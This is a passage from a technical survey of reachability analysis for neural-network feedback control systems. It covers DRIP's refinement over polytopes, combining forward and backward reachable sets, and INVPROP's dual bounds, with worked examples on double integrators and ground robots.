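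Choosing a different network for the same control law does not always help. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which functions can be computed by a ReLU network that a relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs. They constructed such networks for convex piecewise linear functions of one input. They also proved that, if the relaxation treats neurons one at a time, no finite network of this kind can compute even the maximum of two numbers. Their theorem concerns bounds on a network's output rather than repeated refinement, but it shows that the difference between one variable and two is not specific to the example above.

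Relaxing neurons jointly does not remove the problem either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer has two neurons with outputs a and b, and the later layers compute |a − 1| + |b − 1|. The pair (a, b) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the smallest true output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the later layers would return 0. A layer-by-layer convex relaxation therefore cannot give a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all the neurons in each layer together.

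Here, however, refinement recovers the lost precision. Suppose the target requires an output of at most 0.5, which this network never produces. With the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, the first pass leaves only inputs with x₁ ≤ −0.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that smaller box, a + b cannot exceed 1.25, so the output is at least 0.75 and the second pass returns the empty set. A loose relaxation does no lasting harm if each pass can still remove part of the domain. In the example with the distance between two variables, the first pass removed nothing, so there was no smaller domain for a second pass.

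Partitioning can restart a stalled loop. Cutting the square in that example into four quarters makes every neuron stable in the two quarters that contain dangerous states, so the relaxation there is exact. In the other two quarters, the bound on the control input falls from 1 to 0.5, which rules them out. Together, the four quarters give exactly the true set. Mao and colleagues prove in general that joint relaxations become exact once the domain is divided into suitable convex pieces. The number of pieces can be large, so it helps to shrink the domain before dividing it.

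### Relaxing the network over a polytope

The half-spaces define a polytope, but CROWN normally takes a box of inputs, over which the minimum of a linear function follows directly from the signs of its coefficients. Enclosing the polytope in a box for the next pass would add back the corners that the half-spaces cut off. DRIP avoids this by representing the polytope by its vertices.

Every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of the vertices. If the columns of a matrix V are the vertices, each state in the polytope can be written as

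x = V s,  with s ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … = 1

The set of all such weight vectors s is called a simplex. Everett and colleagues add multiplication by V as a linear layer in front of the closed-loop system, so the input to the enlarged network is s. The added layer introduces no error because it is linear.

Bounds over a simplex are as easy to compute as bounds over a box. The smallest value of a linear function of s is its smallest coefficient, which is the value of the original function at one of the vertices. To find the range of a neuron in the first hidden layer, DRIP evaluates the neuron's input at every vertex and takes the smallest and largest results. For later layers, CROWN first bounds the neuron's input with linear functions of the state, then evaluates those functions at the vertices. When CROWN computes the final bounds M and n, it stops just before the extra layer so that they apply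 to the state x rather than the weights s.

The parallelogram from the double integrator shows what this gains. For a target square with sides of length 1 centred on the origin, the parallelogram contains the states with position p and speed s for which p + s and s both lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The box around it allows p to range from −1 to 1. If a neuron's input is p + s, that input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the parallelogram, but from −1.5 to 1.5 over the box. The triangle that relaxes the neuron has an area of 0.125 for the parallelogram and 1.125 for the box, nine times as much. If the input is p + s + 0.75 instead, the neuron is always active over the parallelogram and needs no approximation, but it is unstable over the box.

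Everett and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, DRIP-HPoly, which stores the set only as a list of inequalities. Before each pass, it finds the smallest box around the polytope, using two linear programs per state variable, and relaxes the network over that box. It then intersects the polytope with the new half-spaces, so the result still has slanted sides. The relaxation is somewhat looser, but DRIP-HPoly avoids converting inequalities into vertices, which can require a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Both variants give the same result in the first pass of each time step because D₀ is a box.

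To go further back in time, both variants use the final polytope for one step as the target for the next. This also keeps every dangerous state, because a state in P(2) moves into P(1), which lies inside P̄(1), and the loop keeps every true one-step predecessor of P̄(1). The same argument applies at each further step. Both variants still analyze one step at a time, and any slack left in P̄(1) passes into P̄(2), but the sets no longer have to become boxes between steps. The number of faces can grow quickly, since every face of P̄(1) is an objective in every pass of the following step.

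In the one-dimensional example, four passes at each step give a two-step bound of [−0.5, 2.02] when the relaxation keeps both lower sides of the triangle. The true set is [−0.5, 2]. With CROWN's single lower line, the lower end would be −1, because its rule gives slope 1 in every pass of the second step. ReBReach-LP, the tightest of the earlier methods, gave [−0.5, 2.47] with both lower sides, even though it keeps the constraints of both steps in one problem. In this case, refining the relaxation domain tightens the bound more than linking the steps does. Most of the remaining error comes from an error of 0.008 at the first step, which grows to 0.017 at the second because the controller halves positive states.

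### The double integrator

In 2022, Everett and colleagues used the double integrator to measure the effect of three changes to BReach-LP. They first added the loop, then also used the target's faces as objectives, and finally relaxed the network over the polytope itself. They tested every variant over five steps with the earlier experiments' controller, which has two layers of five neurons, and did not split any set into cells.

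| Variant | Shape of the result | Relaxation domain after the first pass | Outcome with five passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP with the loop | Box | Box | Much tighter than BReach-LP alone |
| DRIP-HPoly | Polytope | Box around the polytope | Nearly exact for three steps, looser for the last two |
| DRIP | Polytope | The polytope | Much tighter than DRIP-HPoly for the last two steps |

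The version with boxes did not improve after five passes. A box must contain the slanted set, so it stops shrinking once each side touches a state that the relaxation cannot rule out. Its corners may contain no such state, but they remain in the domain and keep the relaxation loose. The half-spaces in the other two variants can cut off those corners. The gain from relaxing over the polytope appeared mainly in the last two steps.

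DRIP's error at the fifth step was 371 times smaller than BReach-LP's, with a similar computation time of about 0.3 seconds. Some parts of each pass take more computation in the polytope variants, but closed-form half-spaces replace many of the linear programs. DRIP-HPoly was faster and more accurate than the loop with boxes.

The factor of 371 is the reduction in error, defined as the excess area divided by the area of the true set. The bound itself shrinks by a smaller factor. If the error fell from 50 to 0.135, the bound would shrink from 51 times the true area to 1.135 times, a factor of about 45. BReach-LP was also the loosest of the earlier methods. On the same system and controller, Rober and colleagues had already cut its final error about eightfold with ReBReach-LP, so the improvement over the best earlier method is less than 371-fold. The qualitative result is still convincing because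 the polytopes nearly coincide with the true sets for the first few steps, but the evidence comes from one system with two state variables and ten hidden neurons. DRIP is less reliable in practice over longer horizons, and Kotha and colleagues left it out of a ten-step comparison because its code became numerically unstable.

An exact method for networks this small appeared within months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe each ReLU as a union of its two straight pieces, with a binary variable that selects one of them. A hybrid zonotope is a set described by both continuous and binary variables, and can represent the union of many polytopes compactly. For a double integrator with a larger controller that had layers of ten and five neurons, they computed the exact backprojection sets for five steps in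 0.007 seconds. Checking that none of these sets touched the initial set took another 0.56 seconds. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP both raised a false alarm on the same problem.

Because this method does not relax the network, a wide range of states does not loosen its bounds, and Zhang and colleagues used −40 to 40 for both variables. The difficult step is instead the safety check, a mixed-integer program that adds a binary variable for every neuron at every time step and can take exponential time in the worst case. The method also requires ReLU activations, whereas DRIP accepts any activation function that CROWN can bound, such as the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with DRIP.

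### Certifying the ground robot for every horizon

The other experiment again used the ground robot, with a square obstacle spanning −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Rober, Everett and How had shown that the robot avoids the obstacle for nine steps from one small initial set. Everett and colleagues set out to show that the robot never hits the obstacle, whatever its starting position outside it.

They divided the obstacle into four equal cells, where earlier analyses used 16, and ran DRIP for one time step on each. Dividing the obstacle makes the starting domains smaller. With a speed limit of one unit per second in each coordinate, the backreachable set of the whole obstacle is a square with an area of 16, while the set for a single cell has an area of 9. They then took the convex hull of the four results as the bound for the whole obstacle. After 15 passes, this bound lay entirely inside the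 obstacle.

If some positions inside the obstacle lead to other positions inside it, the bound could not have been empty. A robot that starts inside the obstacle may need more than one second to leave. For such a target, the useful test is whether the one-step set lies inside the target.

If P̄(1) lies within the obstacle, no run that starts outside the obstacle can enter it. Suppose one did, and consider the last position before it first entered. That position is outside the obstacle, but it belongs to P(1) because the next position is inside. Since P(1) lies within P̄(1), the position would also have to be inside the obstacle, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any number of steps before the collision, so a one-step calculation covers every horizon. It assumes that the robot stays in the operating region, since the analysis considered no predecessors outside it.

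This certificate remains valid after taking the convex hull because the obstacle is convex. If the result for each cell lies inside the obstacle, so does the convex hull of those results. Everett and colleagues also simulated 400 runs from random starting positions as an illustration, but the proof does not depend on them.

Rober and colleagues had proved the containment rule earlier. They computed six steps for their quadrotor, but pointed out that the analysis could have stopped after one because the one-step set already lay inside the target. They also gave a more general version for when the one-step set extends beyond the target. Suppose P̄(3) lies inside the target, while P̄(1) and P̄(2) do not. A run that starts outside the target, P̄(1) and P̄(2) cannot enter the target in its first two steps. If it first entered at some later step, its position three steps earlier would belong to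 P(3) and would already be inside the target, so the later entry would not be the first. The run is therefore safe for all time, and the analysis needs only three steps to prove it.

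## Taking the range of states from forward reachable sets

DRIP's starting box does not depend on where the system starts, so it may contain many states that the system never visits. A designer who wants a certificate for one initial set can ignore those states, which a forward analysis identifies. The forward set at each time step can therefore limit the relaxation domain of the backward analysis at the same step. This can tighten the bound considerably, but the guarantee then covers only that initial set.

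### Combining the two analyses

A forward set describes the system t steps after its start, while P(t) describes it t steps before it reaches the target. To match the two time scales, the combined analysis fixes the step s at which a hypothetical collision happens. A state two steps before the collision is therefore a state at time s − 2.

1. Compute sets F(0), F(1), …, F(s), where F(t) contains every state the system can be in at time t if it starts in X₀.
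2. Let B(s) be the part of the target T that lies inside F(s). If B(s) is empty, the forward analysis has already ruled out a collision at step s.
3. For t = s − 1, find a box around the backreachable set of B(t+1) and intersect it with F(t). The result is the relaxation domain D(t).
4. Relax the controller over D(t), and keep only those states in D(t) from which the relaxed system can enter B(t+1). These states form B(t).
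5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier time until t reaches 0 or a set is empty.

Step 4 can use either BReach-LP's linear programs or DRIP's half-spaces, and the refinement loop can repeat it with B(t) as the next domain.

The intersection in step 3 is useful because the two analyses tend to be loose at opposite ends of the run. Errors build up towards the collision in the forward analysis and towards the start in the backward analysis.

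### What an empty set proves

No run that starts in X₀ is in T at step s if any set B(t) is empty or B(0) contains no state of X₀.

To prove this, suppose a run x(0), x(1), …, x(s) starts in X₀ and ends in T. Its last state lies in both T and F(s), so it lies in B(s). Now suppose x(t+1) lies in B(t+1). The previous state, x(t), lies in F(t) by the forward analysis. It also lies in the backreachable set, because the controller's output at x(t) is a permitted input that takes the system into B(t+1). It therefore lies in D(t), where the relaxation is valid, and step 4 cannot remove it, so x(t) lies in B(t). By induction, every B(t) contains x(t), and B(0) contains x(0), which belongs to X₀. If any B(t) is empty or B(0) does not intersect X₀, no such run exists.

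The condition on B(0) matters when F(0) is larger than X₀. For example, if X₀ is a disc and F(0) is the square around it, B(0) may contain only points near the corners of the square, where no run starts.

The proof only requires F(t) to contain every state that a run from X₀ can occupy at time t. An analyst can therefore use any sound forward tool, or run two and intersect their results.

An inconclusive analysis can still prove some initial states safe. By the same argument, every state in X₀ that leads to a collision at step s lies in B(0), so every state in X₀ outside B(0) is safe at that step.

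### Replacing the assumed operating region

Earlier backward methods require the designer to supply an operating region, and their certificates do not cover runs that leave it. Akinwande and colleagues note that this region may be far larger than the set of states that can lead to the target.

With forward sets, the analysis calculates this range from X₀ instead of assuming it. F(t) also applies to a single time step, while an operating region has to cover the whole run. A vehicle that accelerates from rest may reach a high speed after ten seconds, but F(1), the set for one second after the start, excludes high speeds.

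Forward sets can also replace control limits. Akinwande and colleagues note that tight bounds on the controller's outputs are often hard to obtain. Without such bounds, the backward analysis can relax the network over F(t) alone. When bounds are available, the forward analysis can check that the controller's outputs stay within them on every run from X₀.

The disadvantage is that the backward sets lose their generality. Manganaris and colleagues describe forward sets as mainly useful for a specific worst-case initial set, and backward sets as a way for a system to determine in general which states are safe. The sets B(t) can't be used this way because they leave out dangerous states that no run from X₀ visits at the matching time. A new initial set therefore requires a new analysis unless it lies inside X₀.

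### The effect of a tight, loose or wrong forward set

The one-dimensional system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), with the target [−0.5, 0.5], shows both the gain and the restriction. If the system starts in X₀ = [0.4, 4], its state is always positive, so each step halves the state. The forward analysis therefore gives F(1) = [0.2, 2] and F(2) = [0.1, 1]. F(2) overlaps the target, so a collision at step 2 is possible.

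One step back, the backreachable set limits the state to about 3.5 in magnitude, and F(1) narrows this to [0.2, 2]. The neuron's input is positive throughout that range, so the neuron is stable and CROWN returns x' = 0.5x without error. The next state lies in the target exactly when x is at most 1, so a single pass gives

B(1) = [0.2, 1]

Without the forward set, the first pass gave [−0.5, 1.833], and refinement approached the true upper end of 1 without reaching it. With the forward set, the first pass gives the upper end exactly. Another step back gives B(0) = [0.4, 2], which is also exact, since trajectories that start between 0.4 and 2 reach the target at step 2 and those that start above 2 do not.

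B(1) omits the states from −0.5 up to 0.2, which also lead into the target. This is harmless for a system that starts in [0.4, 4], because it cannot be below 0.2 at time 1. But B(1) and B(0) provide no protection for a system that starts at −0.3.

The table shows how the first pass depends on F(1) when the relaxation keeps both lower sides of the triangle.

| Forward set F(1) | Relaxation domain | Result of one pass | Consequence |
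|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 2] | [0.2, 2] | [0.2, 1] | Exact for runs from X₀ |
| [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 1.25] | Valid, with some slack |
| [−4, 4] | [−3.5, 3.5] | [−0.5, 1.833] | Valid, but no gain |
| [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.6] | Omits reachable states that collide |

The forward set [−4, 4] contains the whole backreachable set, so intersecting the two changes nothing and the method gives the same result as BReach-LP. The bound is still valid, but the forward computation doesn't tighten it. This can realistically happen over long horizons, because a forward analysis that boxes its result at every step may produce sets that keep growing even when the true ones shrink.

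An unsound forward set is much more serious. Suppose an engineer estimates F(1) from a few simulations that all start between 0.4 and 1.2. The observed states at time 1 then lie in [0.2, 0.6]. All of them lead into the target, so the backward pass returns [0.2, 0.6], and the next backward step returns [0.4, 1.2]. The analysis would classify every start above 1.2 as safe. But a run that starts at 1.6 moves to 0.8 and then to 0.4, inside the target. The backward calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because each relaxation is correct over the domain it is given. A forward analysis that ignores rounding errors or outside disturbances can cause the same kind of failure.

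A tight forward set can also restart a refinement loop that has stalled. In the earlier example with two variables between −1 and 1, the controller returned half the distance between them, and the loop could not remove any states. If x₁ instead starts between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0, the difference x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so both neurons are stable and the first pass gives the exact set of dangerous starts. The initial set has the same effect as partitioning here because it is one of the quarters that made the relaxation exact.

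### A robot that can pass on either side

A forward set can be useful even if it contains the whole obstacle. Rober and colleagues' ground robot could pass above or below the obstacle, and its forward boxes proved nothing on their own. They are still valid over-approximations, so the backward analysis can use them.

A simplified robot makes the calculation short. Let p be its position along the road and q its sideways distance from the centre line. The controller sets the forward velocity to |q| and the sideways velocity to q, so

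p' = p + |q|,  q' = 2q

The network computes |q| as ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q). A third neuron, which is always active in the range considered here, provides the sideways velocity without relaxation error. The actuators accept velocities between −4 and 4 in each direction. The robot starts with p between −1 and 0 and q between −1 and 1. The obstacle covers p from 1.5 to 2.5 and q from −0.5 to 0.5.

This robot never hits the obstacle. At the start, p is at most |q|. In each step p grows by |q| while |q| doubles, so p never exceeds |q|. But p exceeds |q| everywhere inside the obstacle, where p is at least 1.5 and |q| is at most 0.5. The robot moves away from the centre line as it advances, unless it starts on the line, in which case it does not move.

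Boxes cannot represent this relation between p and q. After one second, the forward box spans p from −1 to 1 and q from −2 to 2, and does not touch the obstacle. After two seconds, it spans p from −1 to 3 and q from −4 to 4, and covers the whole obstacle. Splitting the initial set along the centre line does not help, because the box around the upper half of the runs covers the upper half of the obstacle.

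The combined analysis looks for a collision at step 2. One step earlier, the backreachable box allows p from −2.5 to 6.5 and q from −4.5 to 4.5, and F(1) lies entirely inside it. The relaxation domain is therefore F(1), over which the two lines above the neurons add up to a forward velocity of at most 2. The sideways motion requires q to lie between −0.25 and 0.25. The robot has to reach p = 1.5 with a velocity of at most 2, so p must be at least −0.5. The first pass returns

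−0.5 ≤ p ≤ 1,  −0.25 ≤ q ≤ 0.25

Relaxing over the backreachable box instead would have left p between −2.5 and 2.5, a range more than three times as long.

A second pass over the smaller set completes the proof. The target limits |q| to at most 0.25 in this set, which also limits the forward velocity to at most 0.25. A robot that reaches the obstacle must therefore already have p of at least 1.25. Because of the initial set, p is at most 1 in F(1), so B(1) is empty and no run hits the obstacle at step 2.

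The forward box for step 2 contains the obstacle, but it is still a valid domain for checking whether a collision can occur at step 3. Two passes over it give B(2), with p between 1.25 and 2.5 and |q| at most 0.25. Two more passes at step 1 show that p would have to be at least 1.125, which F(1) again rules out.

A backward analysis without forward sets can also certify this robot if it uses the refinement loop and continues to time 0. Adding forward sets tightens the first pass and lets the analysis stop one step earlier. This hand-built example shows how the combination can help, but not how often it helps with trained controllers.

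### Matching the time steps

A certificate for a horizon of N steps has to rule out a collision at each step from 1 to N. Since F(t) applies to one particular time, each possible collision time needs its own chain of backward sets. The state one step before a collision at step 3 belongs to F(2), while the state one step before a collision at step 8 belongs to F(7). A chain for a collision at step s has s backward steps, so all the chains together need

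1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

backward steps. The three benchmark problems that Akinwande and colleagues use have horizons of 10, 20 and 50 steps. Complete sets of chains for these horizons would need 55, 210 and 1,275 backward steps.

Alternatively, every step can use the same domain, either the union of all the forward sets or a box around it. Whatever the collision time, the state one step earlier lies in this union, so one chain of N backward steps covers every collision time. The proof is the same, except that each of the N backward sets must not intersect X₀.

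The union is looser because it allows states at times when the system cannot be in them. For the simplified robot, a box around F(0), F(1) and F(2) allows p from −1 to 3. The first pass back from the obstacle leaves p between −1 and 2.5, compared with −0.5 to 1 when the domain is F(1) alone. After a second pass at each step, the lower end for p is 1.25 one step before the collision, 1.125 two steps before and 1.0625 three steps before. None of these sets is empty, but they all miss the initial set, where p is at most 0. The certificate therefore still holds, though the analysis has to compute the sets all the way back to the initial time to obtain it.

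Often, not every chain is needed, because the forward analysis has already ruled out a collision at step s if F(s) does not touch the target. If only F(5) and F(6) overlap the target in a horizon of ten steps, the analysis needs two chains with at most 11 backward steps in total, instead of 55. Chains can also end early with an empty set. For the simplified robot over three steps, the chains need three backward steps rather than six. Time matching therefore suits systems that pass an obstacle quickly, while a system that stays near the obstacle for most of the run may require the union.

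### Recurrent controllers and bounds from a forward pass

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu avoid separate backward chains for systems in which recurrent networks represent both the controller and the plant. A recurrent network keeps hidden values from one time step to the next, so its output depends on past inputs as well as the current one.

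For each time t, the method constructs a set of pairs, each linking a starting state to the state it leads to at time t. The forward set consists of the later states in the pairs that start in X₀, and the backward set consists of the starting states in the pairs whose later state lies in the target. One forward construction produces the sets of pairs for all collision times.

The construction needs intermediate bounds for every neuron at every time step. CROWN computes them in a forward pass through the layers and time steps, starting from the whole state domain rather than X₀. Zhang and Xu use the bounds to find the unstable ReLUs and rank them by the area of their triangles. They keep the exact graph for the neurons with the largest triangles, up to a number the user chooses, and use a triangle relaxation for the rest. Tighter intermediate bounds can improve the ranking and the final sets,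 but looser ones do not make the result unsafe.

The pass starts from the whole domain, so the backward sets cover every starting state in it. The algorithm can also take X₀ as its domain. Its intermediate bounds then describe only the values that can occur on runs from X₀ at the matching time steps, and its backward sets omit all other starting states. This amounts to using forward sets as relaxation domains, with the same conditional guarantee.

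The benefit depends on how many neurons become stable. Zhang and Xu tested a system of two carts with springs and dampers, using a plant network with four memory units and a controller network with eight. Starting from a small initial set, they could compute the exact forward sets up to the fifth step by treating nine unstable ReLUs exactly. They do not report how many ReLUs are unstable over the whole state domain, so the experiment does not measure the saving.

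Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis for verification because the initial set is usually much smaller than the state domain. They use backward sets when verification fails. The intersection of a backward set with X₀ contains the initial states that may cause the failure, and all of them do if the sets are exact. Running these states forward through the network gives the unsafe sequences of states, which are more useful to an engineer than a report of an overlap alone. They demonstrated this on the two carts with an unsafe region and a backward set of five steps.

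### Alternating between the two directions

The backward sets can in turn improve the forward analysis. After a backward pass, B(0) contains every starting state that may lead to a collision at step s, so the analysis can ignore all others. It computes new forward sets from B(0), intersects each with the matching B(t), and uses the results as domains for another backward pass. The two directions alternate until the sets stop shrinking or one of them becomes empty.

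The simplified robot shows why a second forward pass can succeed where the first one failed. Suppose the analysis relaxes the network only once at each backward step. For a collision at step 2, the results are as follows:

| Pass | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | p from −1 to 0, q from −1 to 1 | p from −1 to 1, q from −2 to 2 | Box covers the obstacle |
| Backward | p from −1 to 0, q from −0.125 to 0.125 | p from −0.5 to 1, q from −0.25 to 0.25 | Obstacle |
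| Forward again | p from −1 to 0, q from −0.125 to 0.125 | p from −0.5 to 0.125, q from −0.25 to 0.25 | p at most 0.375, so no collision |

The backward pass is inconclusive because its set at time 0 overlaps the initial set, but it does show that only a robot within 0.125 of the centre line could be in the obstacle at step 2. Such a robot moves slowly, so the second forward pass limits p to 0.125 after one second and 0.375 after two, well short of the obstacle at 1.5.

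Alternating forward and backward passes is safe for the same reason the refinement loop is. The first forward pass covers all runs from X₀, including any that collide at step s, and each later pass removes only states that cannot be part of such a collision.

But after the first backward pass, the sets bound only the runs from X₀ that might collide at step s, so the narrowed forward sets are not valid domains for other collision times. For example, at time 1, most runs of the simplified robot lie outside the range of q in the last row of the table. An analysis that alternates between forward and backward passes must either do so separately for each collision time or use sets that cover collisions at any time in the horizon.

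Like the refinement loop, alternation can stop improving before it reaches the exact answer if the relaxation is too loose to remove any more states in either direction.

Researchers had already combined forward and backward analysis for computer programs. Abstract interpretation analyses a program by following sets of possible values through it, instead of running it on individual inputs. Cousot and Cousot (2000) describe a form of it called abstract testing, in which the user specifies initial and final states and the analysis works forward from the initial states and backward from the final ones. In a neural feedback loop, X₀ corresponds to the initial states and the obstacle to the final states.

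Over-approximations in program analysis can also be too loose to prove the desired property. *Verifying Numerical Programs via Iterative Abstract Testing* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by repeating the analysis. A forward pass checks whether the program might violate the property. If it might, a backward pass derives conditions that any violating input must satisfy, which narrows the range of inputs left to examine. The method then splits this range into parts that involve fewer of the program's possible behaviours and analyses each part separately. The conditions on the inputs correspond to B(0), and the splitting handles cases where alternating the two passes stops making progress.

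Two of those researchers, Liqian Chen and Banghu Yin, later worked on neural network controllers with Xinyu Wang, Zengyu Liu and Minghao Li. Their paper, *Verifying neural network controlled systems by combining forward and backward reachability analysis*, appeared at the 25th International Conference on Software Quality, Reliability and Security in 2025. According to Akinwande and colleagues, it uses forward and backward reachability analysis for domain refinement in linear neural feedback systems. The basic scheme above has the same purpose, but the paper's algorithm may differ.

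## Using the target to tighten bounds inside the network

Refinement loops and forward sets both tighten the relaxation by narrowing the range of states. Both methods compute the intermediate bounds from that range alone, working forward from the first layer, and use the target only at the output. But the target also restricts the neurons directly. If the system can enter the target only when a certain neuron's value is below 0.5, the analysis can ignore larger values of that neuron, whichever states produce them. Kotha and colleagues used this idea in their algorithm INVPROP (Inverse Propagation for Neural Network Verification). It applies to any feedforward ReLU network with linear constraints on its output, including a neural feedback loop, because a linear plant adds only linear operations.

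### From an exact problem to a linear program

The preimage of an output set is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. Let f be the network, or the whole closed loop, and let X be the relaxation domain. For a chosen vector c, consider the problem

minimise c·x  subject to  x ∈ X,  H f(x) + d ≤ 0

Here c is a direction in the input space, not the constant term of the plant. The second condition is the output constraint, which describes the target as before, with d = −h. If the minimum is m, every input in the preimage satisfies c·x ≥ m. Any number below m also gives a valid but looser half-space. With two state variables, c = (1, 0) bounds the first variable from below and c = (−1, 0) bounds it from above. The intersection of the tightest half-spaces over all directions is the convex hull of the preimage.

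The exact version of this problem uses a binary variable b for each unstable ReLU. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and b = 0 forces y = 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-complete. Computing the whole preimage exactly is even harder. According to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

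If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program. Eliminating b from the four inequalities leaves exactly the triangle from the earlier sections. This program could also bound any neuron's input, with that input as the objective instead of c·x. Because the program includes the output constraint, these bounds would take the target into account. However, each neuron needs two programs, and solving them repeatedly for a whole network takes too long.

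### Putting a price on the output constraint

INVPROP avoids the solver by using the Lagrangian dual, which moves the output constraint into the objective. Let γ be a vector with one non-negative entry for each face of the target, and consider

minimise c·x + γ·(H f(x) + d)  subject to  x ∈ X

Inside the preimage, H f(x) + d is never positive, so the added term cannot raise the objective. The new minimum is therefore at most m and gives a valid half-space. Each entry of γ weights the penalty for violating one face of the target.

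With the output constraint gone, the objective is a linear function of the network's input and output, which CROWN's usual backward pass can bound from below. The pass starts at the output with coefficients determined by γ and H, and adds c to the coefficients of x when it reaches the input. It bounds each unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient from below by a line αz, whose slope α can be any number between 0 and 1. The last step minimises the resulting linear function over the box X.

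The result, g(α, γ), is a valid lower bound for every permitted choice of α and γ. Its largest value equals the optimum of the linear program with the same intermediate bounds. INVPROP searches for that value by gradient ascent, starting with every α at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025. It can stop at any point and still give a valid bound. LeCates and Wu note that all verifiers of this kind calculate in floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only up to rounding errors.

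To bound a neuron instead of an input, INVPROP leaves out c and adds the neuron to the objective, with a coefficient of 1 for its lower bound and −1 for its upper bound. If γ is zero, the coefficients in later layers are also zero, so the pass effectively starts at that neuron and becomes ordinary bound propagation with adjustable slopes, as in α-CROWN. The best γ therefore never gives a looser bound than ordinary propagation with the same intermediate bounds.

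### The running example in dual form

Take the one-dimensional system x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) again, with the domain [−3.5, 3.5] and the target [−0.5, 0.5]. To find the upper end of the backprojection set, minimise −x subject to x' − 0.5 ≤ 0. The target's other face does not help with this end, so its price is zero. The objective is

−x + γ(x − 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5)

The ReLU has a negative coefficient, so the upper line 0.5x + 1.75 replaces it. This leaves (0.75γ − 1)x − 1.375γ, whose minimum over the domain is

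g(γ) = −3.5·|0.75γ − 1| − 1.375γ

The upper bound on x is −g(γ):

| Price γ | g(γ) | Upper bound on x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4/3 | −1.833 | 1.833 |
| 2 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

A Lagrange multiplier of zero gives the domain limit as the bound. At 4/3, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is 1.833, the same as in the first pass of BReach-LP and DRIP. A multiplier of 2 gives a bound that is still valid but looser than the domain limit.

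The lower end shows the role of α. Here the problem is to minimise x subject to −x' − 0.5 ≤ 0, and the ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the lower line αx replaces it:

g(α, γ) = −3.5·|1 − γ + 0.5αγ| − 0.5γ

With a slope of α = 1, the best multiplier is 2 and the bound is x ≥ −1. With α = 0.5, the best multiplier is 4/3 and the bound improves to −0.667. With α = 0 and a multiplier of 1, the bound reaches the true value, −0.5. CROWN's fixed rule for choosing the slope could keep the bound at −1 in every pass of the refinement loop. INVPROP adjusts the slope and the multiplier together, so it can find the exact bound.

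### Why the bounds need repeated sweeps

In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers, so one sweep from the first layer to the last is enough. When the output constraint has a positive Lagrange multiplier, the backward pass starts at the output and crosses every layer. It then uses the triangle relaxations of later neurons, of neurons in the same layer and of the neuron it is bounding. These relaxations depend on intermediate bounds that the method is still tightening, so tightening one bound can help tighten others.

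INVPROP therefore works in rounds:

1. Compute initial bounds for all neurons with a fast forward method that ignores the output constraint.
2. Go through the layers from the last hidden layer back to the input. Within each layer, improve the lower and upper bounds of all neurons in parallel, with separate values of α and γ for every bound.
3. Use the new intermediate bounds to improve the bound on c·x for each chosen direction c.
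4. Return to step 2 until the bounds on c·x almost stop improving.

A small network from Kotha and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of constraint can narrow a neuron's input range when used together. The network's input x lies between −2 and 2, its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), and the target requires an output between 1 and 1.02. The layer before the first neuron limits that neuron's input to [−2, 2], and the layers after it only require an input of at most 1.02. Intersecting these two ranges gives [−2, 1.02]. The true range is [0, 0.01], about 300 times narrower. It excludes negative x because the output would then be below 1.

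The linear relaxation does not find this range at once. If each round uses the bounds from the round before, the first neuron's input develops as follows:

| Round | Range of the first neuron's input | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] | 1.21 |
| 2 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | 0.0237 |
| 3 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | 0.0141 |

After the second round, the other neuron's input is always positive, so that neuron is stable and adds no more error.

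After the first round, the intermediate bounds no longer hold for every input in X. In the running example, the neuron's input is the state itself, and its upper bound falls to 1.833 although the domain contains the state 3. This is safe because 3 does not lead into the target. As in the refinement loop, no round can exclude an input that leads into the target. Because the bounds depend on the target, a different target requires new ones. If a lower bound exceeds the matching upper bound, no input satisfies all the constraints and the preimage is empty.

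For the double integrator, ten steps before a collision, Kotha and colleagues recorded the effect of each round of tightening. Iteration reduced the total width of the bounds in the second hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and the volume of the final over-approximation by four. Small improvements inside the network can therefore greatly tighten the result at the input, at least when ten copies of the closed loop are chained together. The volumes are estimates from random samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) points out that sound preimage methods don't guarantee in advance how closely they will fit, so they have to measure the fit by sampling.

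### What a smaller range of states cannot express

In the examples with one input, tightening the neurons' bounds has much the same effect as shrinking the domain, but with two inputs the effects can differ. For example, let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, let a single neuron have the input z = x₁ + x₂, and let the target require ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5.

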